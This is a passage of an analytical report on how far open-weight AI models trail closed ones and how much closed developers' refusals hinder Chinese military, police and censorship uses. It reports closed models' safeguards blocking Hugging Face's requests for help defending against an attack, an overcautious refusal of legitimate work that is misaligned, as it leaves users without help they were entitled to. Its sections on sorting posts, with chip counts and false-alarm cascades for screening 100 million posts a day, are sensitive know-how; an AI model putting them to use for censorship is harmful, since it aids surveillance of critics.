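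These figures depend on what counts as catching up. Index scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag in 2026 rose from four months to six.

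Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reached a similar figure by another method. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes Mozilla's analysis of data from METR, a research organisation that rates models by the length of task, in human working hours, that they can complete in half of attempts. Open-weight models reached a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Mozilla also calculated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would take the lead in roughly a year. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and Epoch's figures show the lag growing slightly.

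### Why the estimates differ

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests Chinese models. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek published, the model seemed only about two months behind.

CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. On questions from a school mathematics contest, V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train a model on questions like those in a public test, which raises its score more than its general ability. Epoch thinks open-weight developers probably do this more aggressively than closed ones, and that its own estimate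 of the lag may therefore be too low.

But V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71% on CAISI's public set of hacking puzzles, so secrecy is not the whole explanation. The mathematics questions had become too easy to separate the two models. A new test can be too hard to separate older models, which all score close to zero on it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, and that using the same set of benchmarks for all models is a mistake.

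Zhipu's GLM-5.2 shows how much the choice of test matters. Zhipu released it on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared its hacking skills with those of closed models in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated its lag from Artificial Analysis scores. Their results, along with Zhipu's own claim, range from two months or less to almost seven:

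| Tester | What was compared | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Benchmarks in several fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
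| AISI | Long simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI's two results suggest that open-weight models fall further behind on long tasks. Each of its short tasks tests one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The simulated attack has 32 steps across a company network of about 20 machines, and would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. It also cannot tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has trouble carrying out a long plan.

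Overall, AISI put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It warns against inferring the lag in other capabilities from these results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. The lag may also depend on language. The index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* is mainly in English, so a PLA unit that wants a model to draft documents in Chinese could face a shorter lag than the index indicates, or none.

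Developers of closed models also keep some of their best systems private. A lag measured from a closed model's public release leaves out the months when its developer, or a government with early access, was already using it. Open-weight developers sometimes announce a model before they publish its weights, and the research firm RedMonk says this delay has been growing. Users can't self-host a model until its weights are published, so Raschka was right to count from that date.

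Most of these comparisons use the largest open-weight models, which many organisations cannot run. On Mozilla's chart, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for consumer hardware trailed the best models by a year or less.

### The dispute over cyber capabilities

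AISI did not claim that the gap of four to seven months would last. Two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest advances in cyber capability AISI had ever seen, and GLM-5.2 had not matched them. AISI and CAISI later jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

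In November, the chairmen of the two House committees wrote that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in critical areas such as cybersecurity. The House Homeland Security Committee published their evidence, a September report by an American AI developer that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months before that report, so this example shows a five-month lag. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's cyber index to estimate a longer lag for GLM-5.3, so the six-month assumption was still roughly right. The chairmen have a better case for objecting to the word "safely", since even a six-month lag now lets anyone with enough computers run a model that can hack about as well as the world's best could in the spring.

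### From months to performance

A four-month lag matters more when closed models are improving quickly. The best score on Epoch's index has recently been rising by 13 or 14 points a year. It rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag amounts to about 4.7 points.

Epoch also measured the difference in scores directly and got a larger figure, an average of 8 points, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The figures differ mainly because the four-month lag is a generous estimate for open-weight models. The same calculation with the stricter six-month lag gives 7 points.

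CAISI's method makes it easier to see what such a gap means in practice. Its statisticians treat models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. They give each model a capability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assume that the model's probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

They then convert capability to a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In the May report, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14 (10^(460/400)), so if V4 Pro succeeds at a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The weaker model may be good enough for a user who can check each answer, but probably not for one who needs twenty steps in a row to go right.

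The gap can be much wider where closed models have just made a large advance. CAISI put GLM-5.2 only four months behind on cyber tasks overall. But on ExploitBench, which tests building exploits for the Chrome browser, the model scored 21.4, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Mythos Preview.

### Tasks with a fixed difficulty

Some tasks do not get harder when other people's models improve. An army that wants to translate foreign manuals needs a model that translates well enough, and it gains little from a better one. Once an open-weight model reaches that level, a developer can no longer hinder this work by refusing the army access to a closed model. Many police and censorship tasks are like this, and small models can already do some of them.

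For such a task, a refusal delays the user until a good enough open-weight model comes out. The delay is longest, equal to the full lag between closed and open-weight models, if the user asks as soon as any closed model can do the task. If a good enough open-weight model is already out, the refusal causes no delay.

@IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarizes, in Japanese, RedMonk's account of the market, which focuses less on which model is best than on when models become good enough for practical work. RedMonk thinks closed models reached that point with the November 2025 releases, and open-weight models by April 2026, or July at the latest. On that timeline, a government that a closed developer refused in January 2026 would have waited three to six months for a good enough open-weight model, and one refused in September would already have had one available.

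A delay of a few months can still matter. A government that wants a tool for an election in eight weeks may get it too late, and a developer that refuses to help in a short war may keep its model out of it entirely. The delay also gives other people time to prepare. But a developer cannot permanently keep a government from having a translation or document-sorting system by withholding its own model, as long as other developers keep publishing better weights.

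The difficulty can also change if people react to the system. Critics of a government may start using code words once they learn that the ministry uses a model to read their posts. The ministry then needs a model that can work out the new words, and both sides may keep adapting.

### Contests with a rival

In a contest, how good a model needs to be depends on the opponent's model. Suppose one country's hackers use the best open-weight model to look for flaws in a network, while the defenders use a better closed model to find and fix them first. Both sides' models improve every few months. If the lag and the pace of progress stay the same, the attackers always remain behind by about the same amount. A refusal can therefore matter for as long as the gap lasts, even though it delayed the translation task by only a few months.

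AISI similarly describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can strengthen their systems before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. The lag helps only if defenders use the time, and it helps most when closed developers give them early access. The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos suggests that some American defenders may be further ahead than public releases imply.

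Attackers, however, don't have to take on the best-defended targets. The House committees cite public reports that someone used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days in September and October 2026. The model trailed the best closed ones but was good enough against those targets. The committees present the attack in their foreword as a warning about Chinese models, but they don't show how much of it depended on the model.

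When developers fix a security flaw, the change to the program can become public before users receive the update. In an October test by Epoch, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Building the exploit is a task of fixed difficulty, so an attacker doesn't need a better model than Mozilla's engineers have, only one that can finish before the update arrives. Mozilla could do more to protect its users by shortening the delay between the public fix and the update than by using a stronger model.

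A weaker model may also be cheap enough to try many times. AISI estimated that, at list prices, one run of its long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 89% (1 − 0.8^10). Repetition does not help with a step the model can never do, and V4 Pro did get less far in the simulation. Repetition is also little use to a commander who gets only one chance to choose a target.

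A weaker model that answers can be more useful than a stronger one that refuses. According to RedMonk, when Hugging Face came under attack, it tried to get help from closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. The company used Zhipu's GLM for its defence instead. An army whose closed model refuses many military questions could have the same problem, while its rival uses a weaker model that answers them.

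These cases show that the lag gives developers less reliable leverage than a simple comparison of scores would suggest. Their leverage is greatest when the two sides meet directly, the quality of the model decides much of the outcome, and the rival is using the better model. Finding new flaws in well-defended software may meet all these conditions, but the office work in the PLA's tenders does not.

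### The user's own delay

A military has to choose, install, adapt and test a published model before using it, and newer models keep coming out in the meantime. Its system therefore trails the best closed model by the capability lag plus this adoption delay.

For the Chinese projects built on Llama, the delay in adopting open models probably added more to the gap than the models' own lag behind closed ones, which Epoch put at about three months on average in those years. The ChatBIT paper came out in June 2024, about 16 months after Llama 1, its probable base, and 11 months after Llama 2. When Cheung described AVIC's and NORINCO's work in November 2024, the Llama 2 models they had used were more than 15 months old. Some of this time went into writing and publishing the papers, so the models were probably newer when the experiments were run. But a system that soldiers can rely on is harder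 to finish than an experiment, so it could lag further.

The ChatBIT team had better models to choose from by then. On Epoch's index, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scores 105.3. Alibaba's Qwen-14B, released in September 2023, about nine months before the paper, is nearly the same size and scores 112.4. The 7-point difference is about half a year of progress at the current pace. The team already had Llama, so Meta's refusal did not cause this loss, and a more permissive licence would not have prevented it.

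Rivals have adoption delays as well. In a contest between two armies, what matters is the difference between the systems they are actually using:

distance behind = capability lag + own adoption delay − rival's adoption delay

Suppose a PLA unit uses open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by four months, and takes six months to put one into service. It would match a new closed model's capability ten months after that model's release, two months before an American unit that took a year to put the closed model itself into service. A year is plausible, since the Pentagon needed seven months just to replace Claude with models that were already available.

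A refusal can also lengthen the adoption delay. A customer that uses a closed model over the internet can often switch to a new version on the day it comes out. A self-hosting unit has to bring in the new weights, repeat its fine-tuning and test the result, so losing access to the closed model may set it back by more than the capability lag alone. The difference is smaller on a classified network, where someone has to install and approve closed models too.

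A unit's lag also depends on how often it updates. If it installs the newest open-weight model once a year, that model will be six months old on average, plus any delay in getting it to work. Six months is already longer than the four-month lag that Epoch measured. The unit could gain more by updating every three months than by persuading an American developer to sell it the best closed model once a year.

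## Surveillance, censorship and police work that small models can do

Most police work with AI, like translating foreign manuals, does not get harder over time. An interior ministry can therefore do much of its surveillance with small models that anyone can download, and some of it without a language model.

### Faces, voices and records

Face recognition uses different kinds of neural network from chatbots. One network finds the faces in a camera image. Another, trained so that two pictures of the same person produce similar results, turns each face into a list of a few hundred numbers. The system then looks for the closest match among lists made from identity photographs. These networks typically have tens of millions of parameters, while even a small chatbot has a billion or more. Chinese police were using face recognition years before ChatGPT appeared. Tracking vehicles is even easier,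 because a camera system can read their number plates. Neither task needs a chatbot, so a company can't prevent them by refusing to supply one.

A language model that accepts images can add conveniences, such as letting an officer search recordings by typing "man with a red umbrella". Cheung and Lau report that Chinese police are building DeepSeek into video surveillance to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds in real time. DeepSeek's best-known models at the time, V3 and R1, accepted only text, so unless the police were using one of the company's lesser-known image models, other programs must have done the recognising, and DeepSeek could only have summarised or interpreted their results.

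A government can transcribe speech with Whisper, a model whose weights OpenAI published in 2022. Its largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters, and it transcribes nearly 100 languages. Uyghur is not one of them, so to transcribe Uyghur phone calls, police would have to train Whisper on recordings or find another model. In the same year, Meta published translation models for 200 languages, including Uyghur and Tibetan, the smallest of which has 600 million parameters. Such models are often good enough to show whether a conversation is worth sending to a human translator. They are less reliable for slang, dialect and bad phone lines, and a court or an interrogator would need something better.

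Linking records often takes no AI. An example is the proposed Uyghur travel-warning system, which OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also covers. Chinese travellers buy train and plane tickets with identity documents, so an ordinary database can match most bookings to police records by identity number. A language model could help with messier records, such as when different offices have written a Uyghur name in different Chinese characters. Another government trying to copy the system would probably have more trouble getting the bookings than finding a model.

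### How well small models sort text

Language models can save censors the most work by sorting posts according to subject and political risk. According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), tens of thousands of people in China are employed to monitor online opinion. Researchers rarely publish tests of models on real censorship, but they have tested them on similar jobs.

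In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) fine-tuned ModernBERT, a model that reads text but does not write it, to classify terrorist attacks from short descriptions. The model had to assign each attack to one or more of nine types, such as bombing or kidnapping. ModernBERT has 149 million parameters, about one-fiftieth as many as the smallest Llama 3.1 model. After training on 170,623 attacks from before 2017, it correctly labelled 75.5% of 37,709 later ones.

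ConfliBERT, which other researchers had pre-trained on texts about armed conflict, scored 79.3% on the same attacks. But Meher found that the two models had almost the same F1 score on common types of attack. F1 is a score out of 1 that falls when a model misses attacks of a given type or wrongly labels others as that type. ModernBERT scored 0.95 on bombings and 0.92 on kidnappings, and ConfliBERT scored 0.96 and 0.91. For common categories, fine-tuning a general model can therefore work about as well as pre-training a specialised one, which is much more expensive.

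A larger model may add little accuracy. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to sort patent documents into five classes. It got 86.0% right, compared with 85.4% for PatentBERT, a specialised model about one-ninth the size.

Removing unwanted posts from online communities is closer to censorship. *SLM-Mod* (2024) found that fine-tuned models with fewer than 15 billion parameters consistently did this better than OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also had higher recall, meaning they caught a larger share of the posts that moderators wanted removed. GPT-4o is old now, and a newer closed model might outperform the small ones. But the posts have not become harder to judge, so the small models should still be about as useful to a moderator as they were in 2024.

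Even without fine-tuning, larger models do not always help. *Watch Your Language* (2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro on finding toxic posts, and found only marginal improvement from one to the next. It also found that performance changed a lot when a company updated the model behind its service. A ministry that hosts its own model avoids this problem.

But small models depend heavily on fine-tuning. *Adapting Large Language Models for Content Moderation* (2023) found that models with 7 and 13 billion parameters moderated content poorly before fine-tuning but beat GPT-3.5 after it. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 40 open-weight models on sorting people's requests by what they wanted, with no examples. The best, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, averaged only 0.660 out of 1. A police department that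 downloads a model and tells it to find "dangerous" posts without fine-tuning it should expect poor results.

A Chinese ministry probably has plenty of training examples, because human censors have spent years deciding what to delete. A country that is only starting to censor its internet would not have these records, but it could pay people to label posts or have a larger model do it. *ChineseHarm-Bench* (2025) used a larger model, GPT-4o, to generate examples for training models with fewer than a billion parameters to detect harmful Chinese content. An open-weight model could generate the examples instead, though the results might be worse.

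Rare events are harder to classify. Meher's model did very well on bombings, which made up 36% of the labels in the test, but poorly on hijackings, which made up 0.4%, even though its training gave each hijacking about 136 times the weight of a bombing. ConfliBERT also struggled with the rarest types, although most of its lead came from them. Calls to join a protest are also rare among ordinary posts, and their authors may disguise them. A small model that is good at telling politics from sport may therefore still miss many of the posts a ministry most wants to find.

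### The leaked instructions for sorting news

In early 2025 Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found a large collection of data on an unsecured Chinese server linked to the search company Baidu. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (March 2025) analyses a small part of it. The collection contains articles from about February to December 2024, ranging from official announcements to sensational opinion pieces. Each comes with the same instruction telling a language model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and put the article into one of 38 categories.

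Most of the categories the researchers mention are ordinary, such as culture and sport. The three with the highest priority are military matters, social developments and current affairs. Social developments include emergencies and complaints about living conditions, and current affairs include Taiwanese politics. The instruction's stated purpose is to filter information for "public opinion monitoring", an industry that tells Chinese officials and companies what people are saying online. State media, private companies and universities began setting up monitoring centres around 2008, and in 2013 local governments made up 57% of the clients.

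The collection's purpose is uncertain, though news reports often describe it as training data for censorship. The instruction is only to categorize the article, not to judge whether it should be deleted. The China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu had created the data, or find out whether a company or a regulator had chosen the categories. Global Voices gives the collection's size as 300 gigabytes and 133,000 pieces of content, or about 2.3 megabytes each. Chinese text takes about three bytes per character, so an article of that size would be as long as several novels. Either most of the data was something other than these articles, or 133,000 counts only some of them.

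Still, the collection shows how simple the task is. When the researchers gave Baidu's Ernie Bot the instruction and an article, it returned a category in a format other software could read. The sorting was not always consistent. Articles about officials convicted of corruption appeared under both social developments and current affairs, but both categories have top priority, so an analyst would probably have seen them anyway. Whoever owned the data could have used the large model's answers to train a small one, which would then sort new articles much more cheaply. The 133,000 labelled articles would be nearly as many examples as the 170,623 attacks Meher used.

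### A hundred million posts a day

Suppose a ministry wants to check 100 million posts a day, each about 100 tokens long. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the work comes to

100,000,000 × 100 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 116,000 tokens a second

or about 1,157 posts a second. The ministry can find out roughly how many chips this takes by dividing 1,157 by the number of texts that one chip can sort in a second. Yousefiramandi and Cooney measured this for several models on an L4, a fairly modest Nvidia chip with 24 gigabytes of memory. The last column of the table applies their speeds to the ministry's posts:

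| Fine-tuned model | Parameters | Patents sorted correctly | Texts per second on one chip | Chips for 100 million texts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 149 million | 85.2% | 93.45 | 13 |
| PatentBERT | 346 million | 85.4% | 35.51 | 33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 billion | 84.7% | 4.56 | 254 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 billion | 84.9% | 1.87 | 619 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.2 billion | 82.6% | 0.74 | 1,565 |

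The smallest model was about 50 times as fast as the 3-billion-parameter Llama and just as accurate. The Llama model's 86.0% came from a different LoRA setting. Yousefiramandi and Cooney also trained a small model on a large one's answers. It ran about as fast as ModernBERT and lost at most 1.5 points of accuracy.

These chip counts are rough. Patent texts are probably longer than social media posts, so the ministry might need fewer chips than the table suggests. But people post more in the evening than overnight, and if the busiest hour had three times the average traffic, the ministry would need 38 chips running ModernBERT to keep up. Even then, a single room of equipment could handle the posts of a large country.

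Mistakes are a bigger problem than computing power. Nearly all posts are harmless, so a model that wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts will produce up to a million false alarms a day. A 1% rate may be optimistic, since the models in the table misclassified about 15% of patents. But separating political posts from everything else should be easier than classifying patents.

Suppose that 10,000 of the day's posts are ones the ministry is looking for, and the model finds 90% of them. It will flag those 9,000 posts and about 999,900 harmless ones, so only one flag in 112 will be right. If an officer needs 30 seconds to check each flag, the ministry will need about 1,050 people working eight-hour shifts.

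The ministry could reduce the officers' load by using the slower Llama model to reread only the flagged posts, which would take seven more chips. If the second model dismissed 90% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real finds, officers would have about 108,000 posts left to check, which 113 people could do. The ministry would miss another 900 of the posts it wanted. The second model might do worse, because both models may misread the same jokes.

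How much these errors matter to the ministry depends on what it does with the flags. If it deletes flagged posts automatically, it needs no officers to check them, and the errors mostly hurt the people whose harmless posts disappear. If it sends police to someone's door, each false alarm wastes officers' time. A government that cares little about wrongly censoring people can therefore use a worse model than one that has to justify its decisions in court.

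### What Chinese police do with DeepSeek

Some police departments in China are now trying DeepSeek for the kind of work that researchers in Yueqing studied with Llama. According to Cheung and Lau, departments are testing it to compile case data, write incident reports and advise officers at the scene. Writers in police journals also hope it will predict trouble by combining traffic, online behaviour and population data.

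Most of these projects were still pilots in October 2025. Cheung and Lau write that local police mainly used DeepSeek to draft documents and do other basic tasks, and that police work still depended heavily on manpower. They cite Minxin Pei's book *The Sentinel State* for this passage, but it came out in 2024, before R1, so it can support only the point about manpower. The description of how police use DeepSeek is therefore probably their own judgement. It is plausible because drafting is the easiest use to introduce, but departments may have adopted other uses since then.

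Drafting a routine police report doesn't take a leading model, because the officer supplies the facts, the report follows a standard form, and the officer can correct the result. A model with a few billion parameters can probably do this, and one of DeepSeek's distilled models should manage it comfortably. The evidence is weaker than for sorting text, because a pilot shows that police are trying a tool but provides little evidence of its accuracy.

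Summarising a large case file is riskier. If a model leaves out an alibi or invents a detail, an officer who reads only the summary will not notice. A larger model is likely to make fewer of these mistakes, but a department that wants to be sure will still need someone to read the file. As with false alarms, much depends on whether the police care about accuracy.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

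OpenAI does not allow access to its models from China, but people who appear to work for the Chinese authorities use them anyway. The company's reports on banned accounts give some idea of what these users still want from a closed model.

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of accounts that OpenAI banned early that year. The users were promoting a tool that would search X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend protests about human rights in China. They claimed to have sent its findings to Chinese embassies and to agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain, but OpenAI could not verify this.

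One user asked ChatGPT to correct the tool's code. The code most often named Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, running through Ollama, a program for using downloaded models on one's own computer. OpenAI did not know whether anyone had put the tool into service. If someone did, banning the ChatGPT accounts would not have stopped the tool. A model of this size would be fast enough for a limited search. In the patent tests, Mistral 7B processed about 20,000 to 64,000 texts a day on one chip, depending on the method.

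OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi. Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month, had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The user's draft plan included spreading hostile comments about her, accusing her of far-right sympathies, and sending complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts that posed as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan.

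About two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had gone ahead with most of the themes in the draft. OpenAI found matching memes and hashtags on X, YouTube and other platforms, and these did not appear to come from its models. The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most, and perhaps not at all, since the user already had a detailed plan.

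The report does not show that a Chinese model took over the planning, and the user's colleagues could have finished the plan without AI. In a separate monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the same province had experimented with DeepSeek R1, Qwen 2.5 and YOLOv8, a small program that finds objects such as people and cars in images. In updates, the user mentioned AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing posts, mostly with models that the teams ran themselves. OpenAI could not confirm the experiments.

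The campaign failed for reasons that had little to do with AI. Most of the posts that OpenAI found on X had no likes or replies, and the YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each. The user reported that the platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. In the wider effort, the user's unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them received over 300 shares or comments. The social media companies hindered the campaign more than OpenAI did, because they could close the accounts that spread its messages.

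Other methods in the user's reports relied on people. Officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's family, which no model's refusal would have prevented. Operators disguised as American immigration officials warned a dissident about their public statements. The user claimed that 300 people were working on such operations in one province. OpenAI could not verify many of these claims.

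### Where a refusal still has an effect

Refusals have more effect on work that takes many steps. To find out who runs an anonymous account, an investigator may have to compare writing styles, follow payments and rule out dozens of suspects. A model doing this alone has to keep track of a long plan. British government tests of hacking suggest that open-weight models lag further behind closed ones on long tasks than on short ones. A police force without access to the best closed models might have to wait several more months for such a system, or keep using detectives.

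But a better model does not help if the information is missing. In 2025 a user OpenAI banned asked ChatGPT who was funding an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. OpenAI says its models returned only public information, which did not include the answers. A police force that can demand bank and phone records may learn more by using a weak model on those records than by using a strong one on the open internet.

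Closed models may also have an advantage in writing for foreigners. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write English posts criticising American data centres and tariffs. Both could have used Chinese models, and OpenAI does not know why they didn't. They may have wanted more natural English, or have been used to ChatGPT. When one group asked for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li, the model refused. The refusal probably hindered the group very little, since almost any model, or any person, could write them instead.

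The same report gives an example of a model refusing part of a request. A user asked ChatGPT to design a system to collect posts by "key persons", download their videos and send out warnings. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing the data, which is easy to find elsewhere, but did not explain how to collect it. Collecting the data takes programming work, so the omission might have hindered a ministry without good programmers.

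Closed developers can probably hinder such systems most while they are being built. Small models can sort the posts once the system is running, but someone has to write the software that gathers them, and the best closed models are very good at writing software. A refusal at this stage makes the project slower and more expensive, especially for a ministry with few engineers. A refusal would have mattered less to the programmer in the Peer Review case, whose other code already referred to Qwen and DeepSeek.

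## Chips needed to run the models, and export controls

A program that sorts posts can run on a few dozen modest chips, but the largest open-weight models need some of the most powerful hardware on sale. American companies design most of that hardware, and the US government restricts who may buy it. If a government has already downloaded a model, how much these restrictions can hinder it depends first on how many chips the model needs.

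### How much memory a model takes

To run quickly, a model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that do the calculations. The total is roughly

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the 13-billion-parameter Llama that the ChatBIT team adapted takes up 26 gigabytes. Users can round the weights to 8 or 4 bits, a step called quantisation, which shrinks the model but makes it somewhat less accurate. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 35 at 4 bits.

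Working memory holds the results of calculations on the text so far, so that the computer does not have to repeat them for each new token. For every token, Llama 1 adds two lists of 5,120 numbers in each of its 40 layers. At two bytes per number, that is 819,200 bytes per token, or about 1.6 gigabytes for a conversation of 2,000 tokens. Twenty such conversations at once would take up about 33 gigabytes, more than the model itself. Newer models need much less memory per token, but people give them much longer texts.

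Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and its H200 has 141. The table shows the fewest chips that can hold the weights alone:

| Parameters | Bits per weight | Size of weights | H100 chips | H200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 16 | 26 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 70 billion | 16 | 140 GB | 2 | 1 |
| 70 billion | 4 | 35 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 16 | 2,000 GB | 25 | 15 |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 8 |
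| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | 7 | 4 |

These chips usually come in servers of eight. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so a model of about a trillion parameters, such as Mistral Large 4, does not fit on one server at 16 bits per parameter. It does fit at 8 bits, which leaves about 128 gigabytes for conversations, or at 4 bits, which leaves about 628. A government that accepts some rounding of the model's weights can therefore run one of the largest open-weight models on a single server.

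Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, which cuts the calculation to about one-eighteenth of what using all of them would require. The server still needs enough memory for all 671 billion, because the next token may need different experts and a busy server processes many people's tokens at once.

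A server's ordinary memory is cheaper than GPU memory and can be much larger, but it is slower. To write one token, the processor has to read every weight it uses for that token. Two H100s together can read about 6,700 gigabytes a second, enough to read a 140-gigabyte model 48 times. Ordinary memory that reads 400 gigabytes a second would allow fewer than three tokens a second with that model. R1 at one byte per parameter uses only 37 gigabytes of weights for each token, so the same memory could produce up to 11 tokens a second, which is enough for one patient analyst but not for an office.

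### Sixteen H100s for a PLA laboratory

The sixteen H100s that the PLA laboratory asked for in May 2025 have far more memory than its two models take up. At 16 bits, "DeepSeek-70B" needs two chips and Qwen-32B, at 64 gigabytes, needs one, so three of the sixteen could hold both sets of weights. At 4 bits, both models would fit together on a single chip.

If the laboratory ran the larger model on one server of eight H100s, the weights would leave 500 of the server's 640 gigabytes free. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably based on a Llama model that needs about 0.33 megabytes of working memory per token, or about 2.6 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. The server could therefore hold around 190 of these conversations at once, and a second server running Qwen could hold at least as many. A single laboratory would hardly need that capacity to answer its researchers' questions, but it could use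 it to put thousands of questions to the models automatically.

It may also have wanted to train the models further, which takes far more memory than running them. A common way of fine-tuning every weight needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes. The match could be a coincidence, since two servers are a natural size for an order and some methods use less memory. Hu and colleagues needed only about 7 bytes per parameter to fine-tune GPT-3 in full. But a general model would probably need extra training for the laboratory's research on sensors.

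If the laboratory failed to get its H100s, it could still have run both models on weaker hardware. Fine-tuning would have been harder, but the laboratory could have used LoRA, which needs little more memory than the weights themselves.

McFaul and Bresnick describe two more of the hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware that the PLA published between 2023 and 2026. In July 2025 a buyer wanted a server with Nvidia H20 chips for a simulation that might have involved modelling weapons. A year earlier, a PLA unit asked to rent 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. Core-hours measure time on conventional processors, so this unit may have been more interested in physical simulation than in language models. Most of the requests they reviewed were for chips to install on the buyer's own premises, where self-hosted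 models would run.

### American rules on the H20 and H200

The United States broadly restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to more chips and to Chinese companies' operations abroad, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. A central measure in the rules is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

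Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits for China. It has about one-seventh of the H100's TPP but 96 gigabytes of memory, more than the H100 has. Eight H20s can therefore hold R1 at one byte per parameter, while eight H100s cannot. A limit on speed mainly hinders training, which takes an enormous amount of calculation, so Chinese buyers still had a chip well suited to running a finished model.

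The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed itself about three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences.

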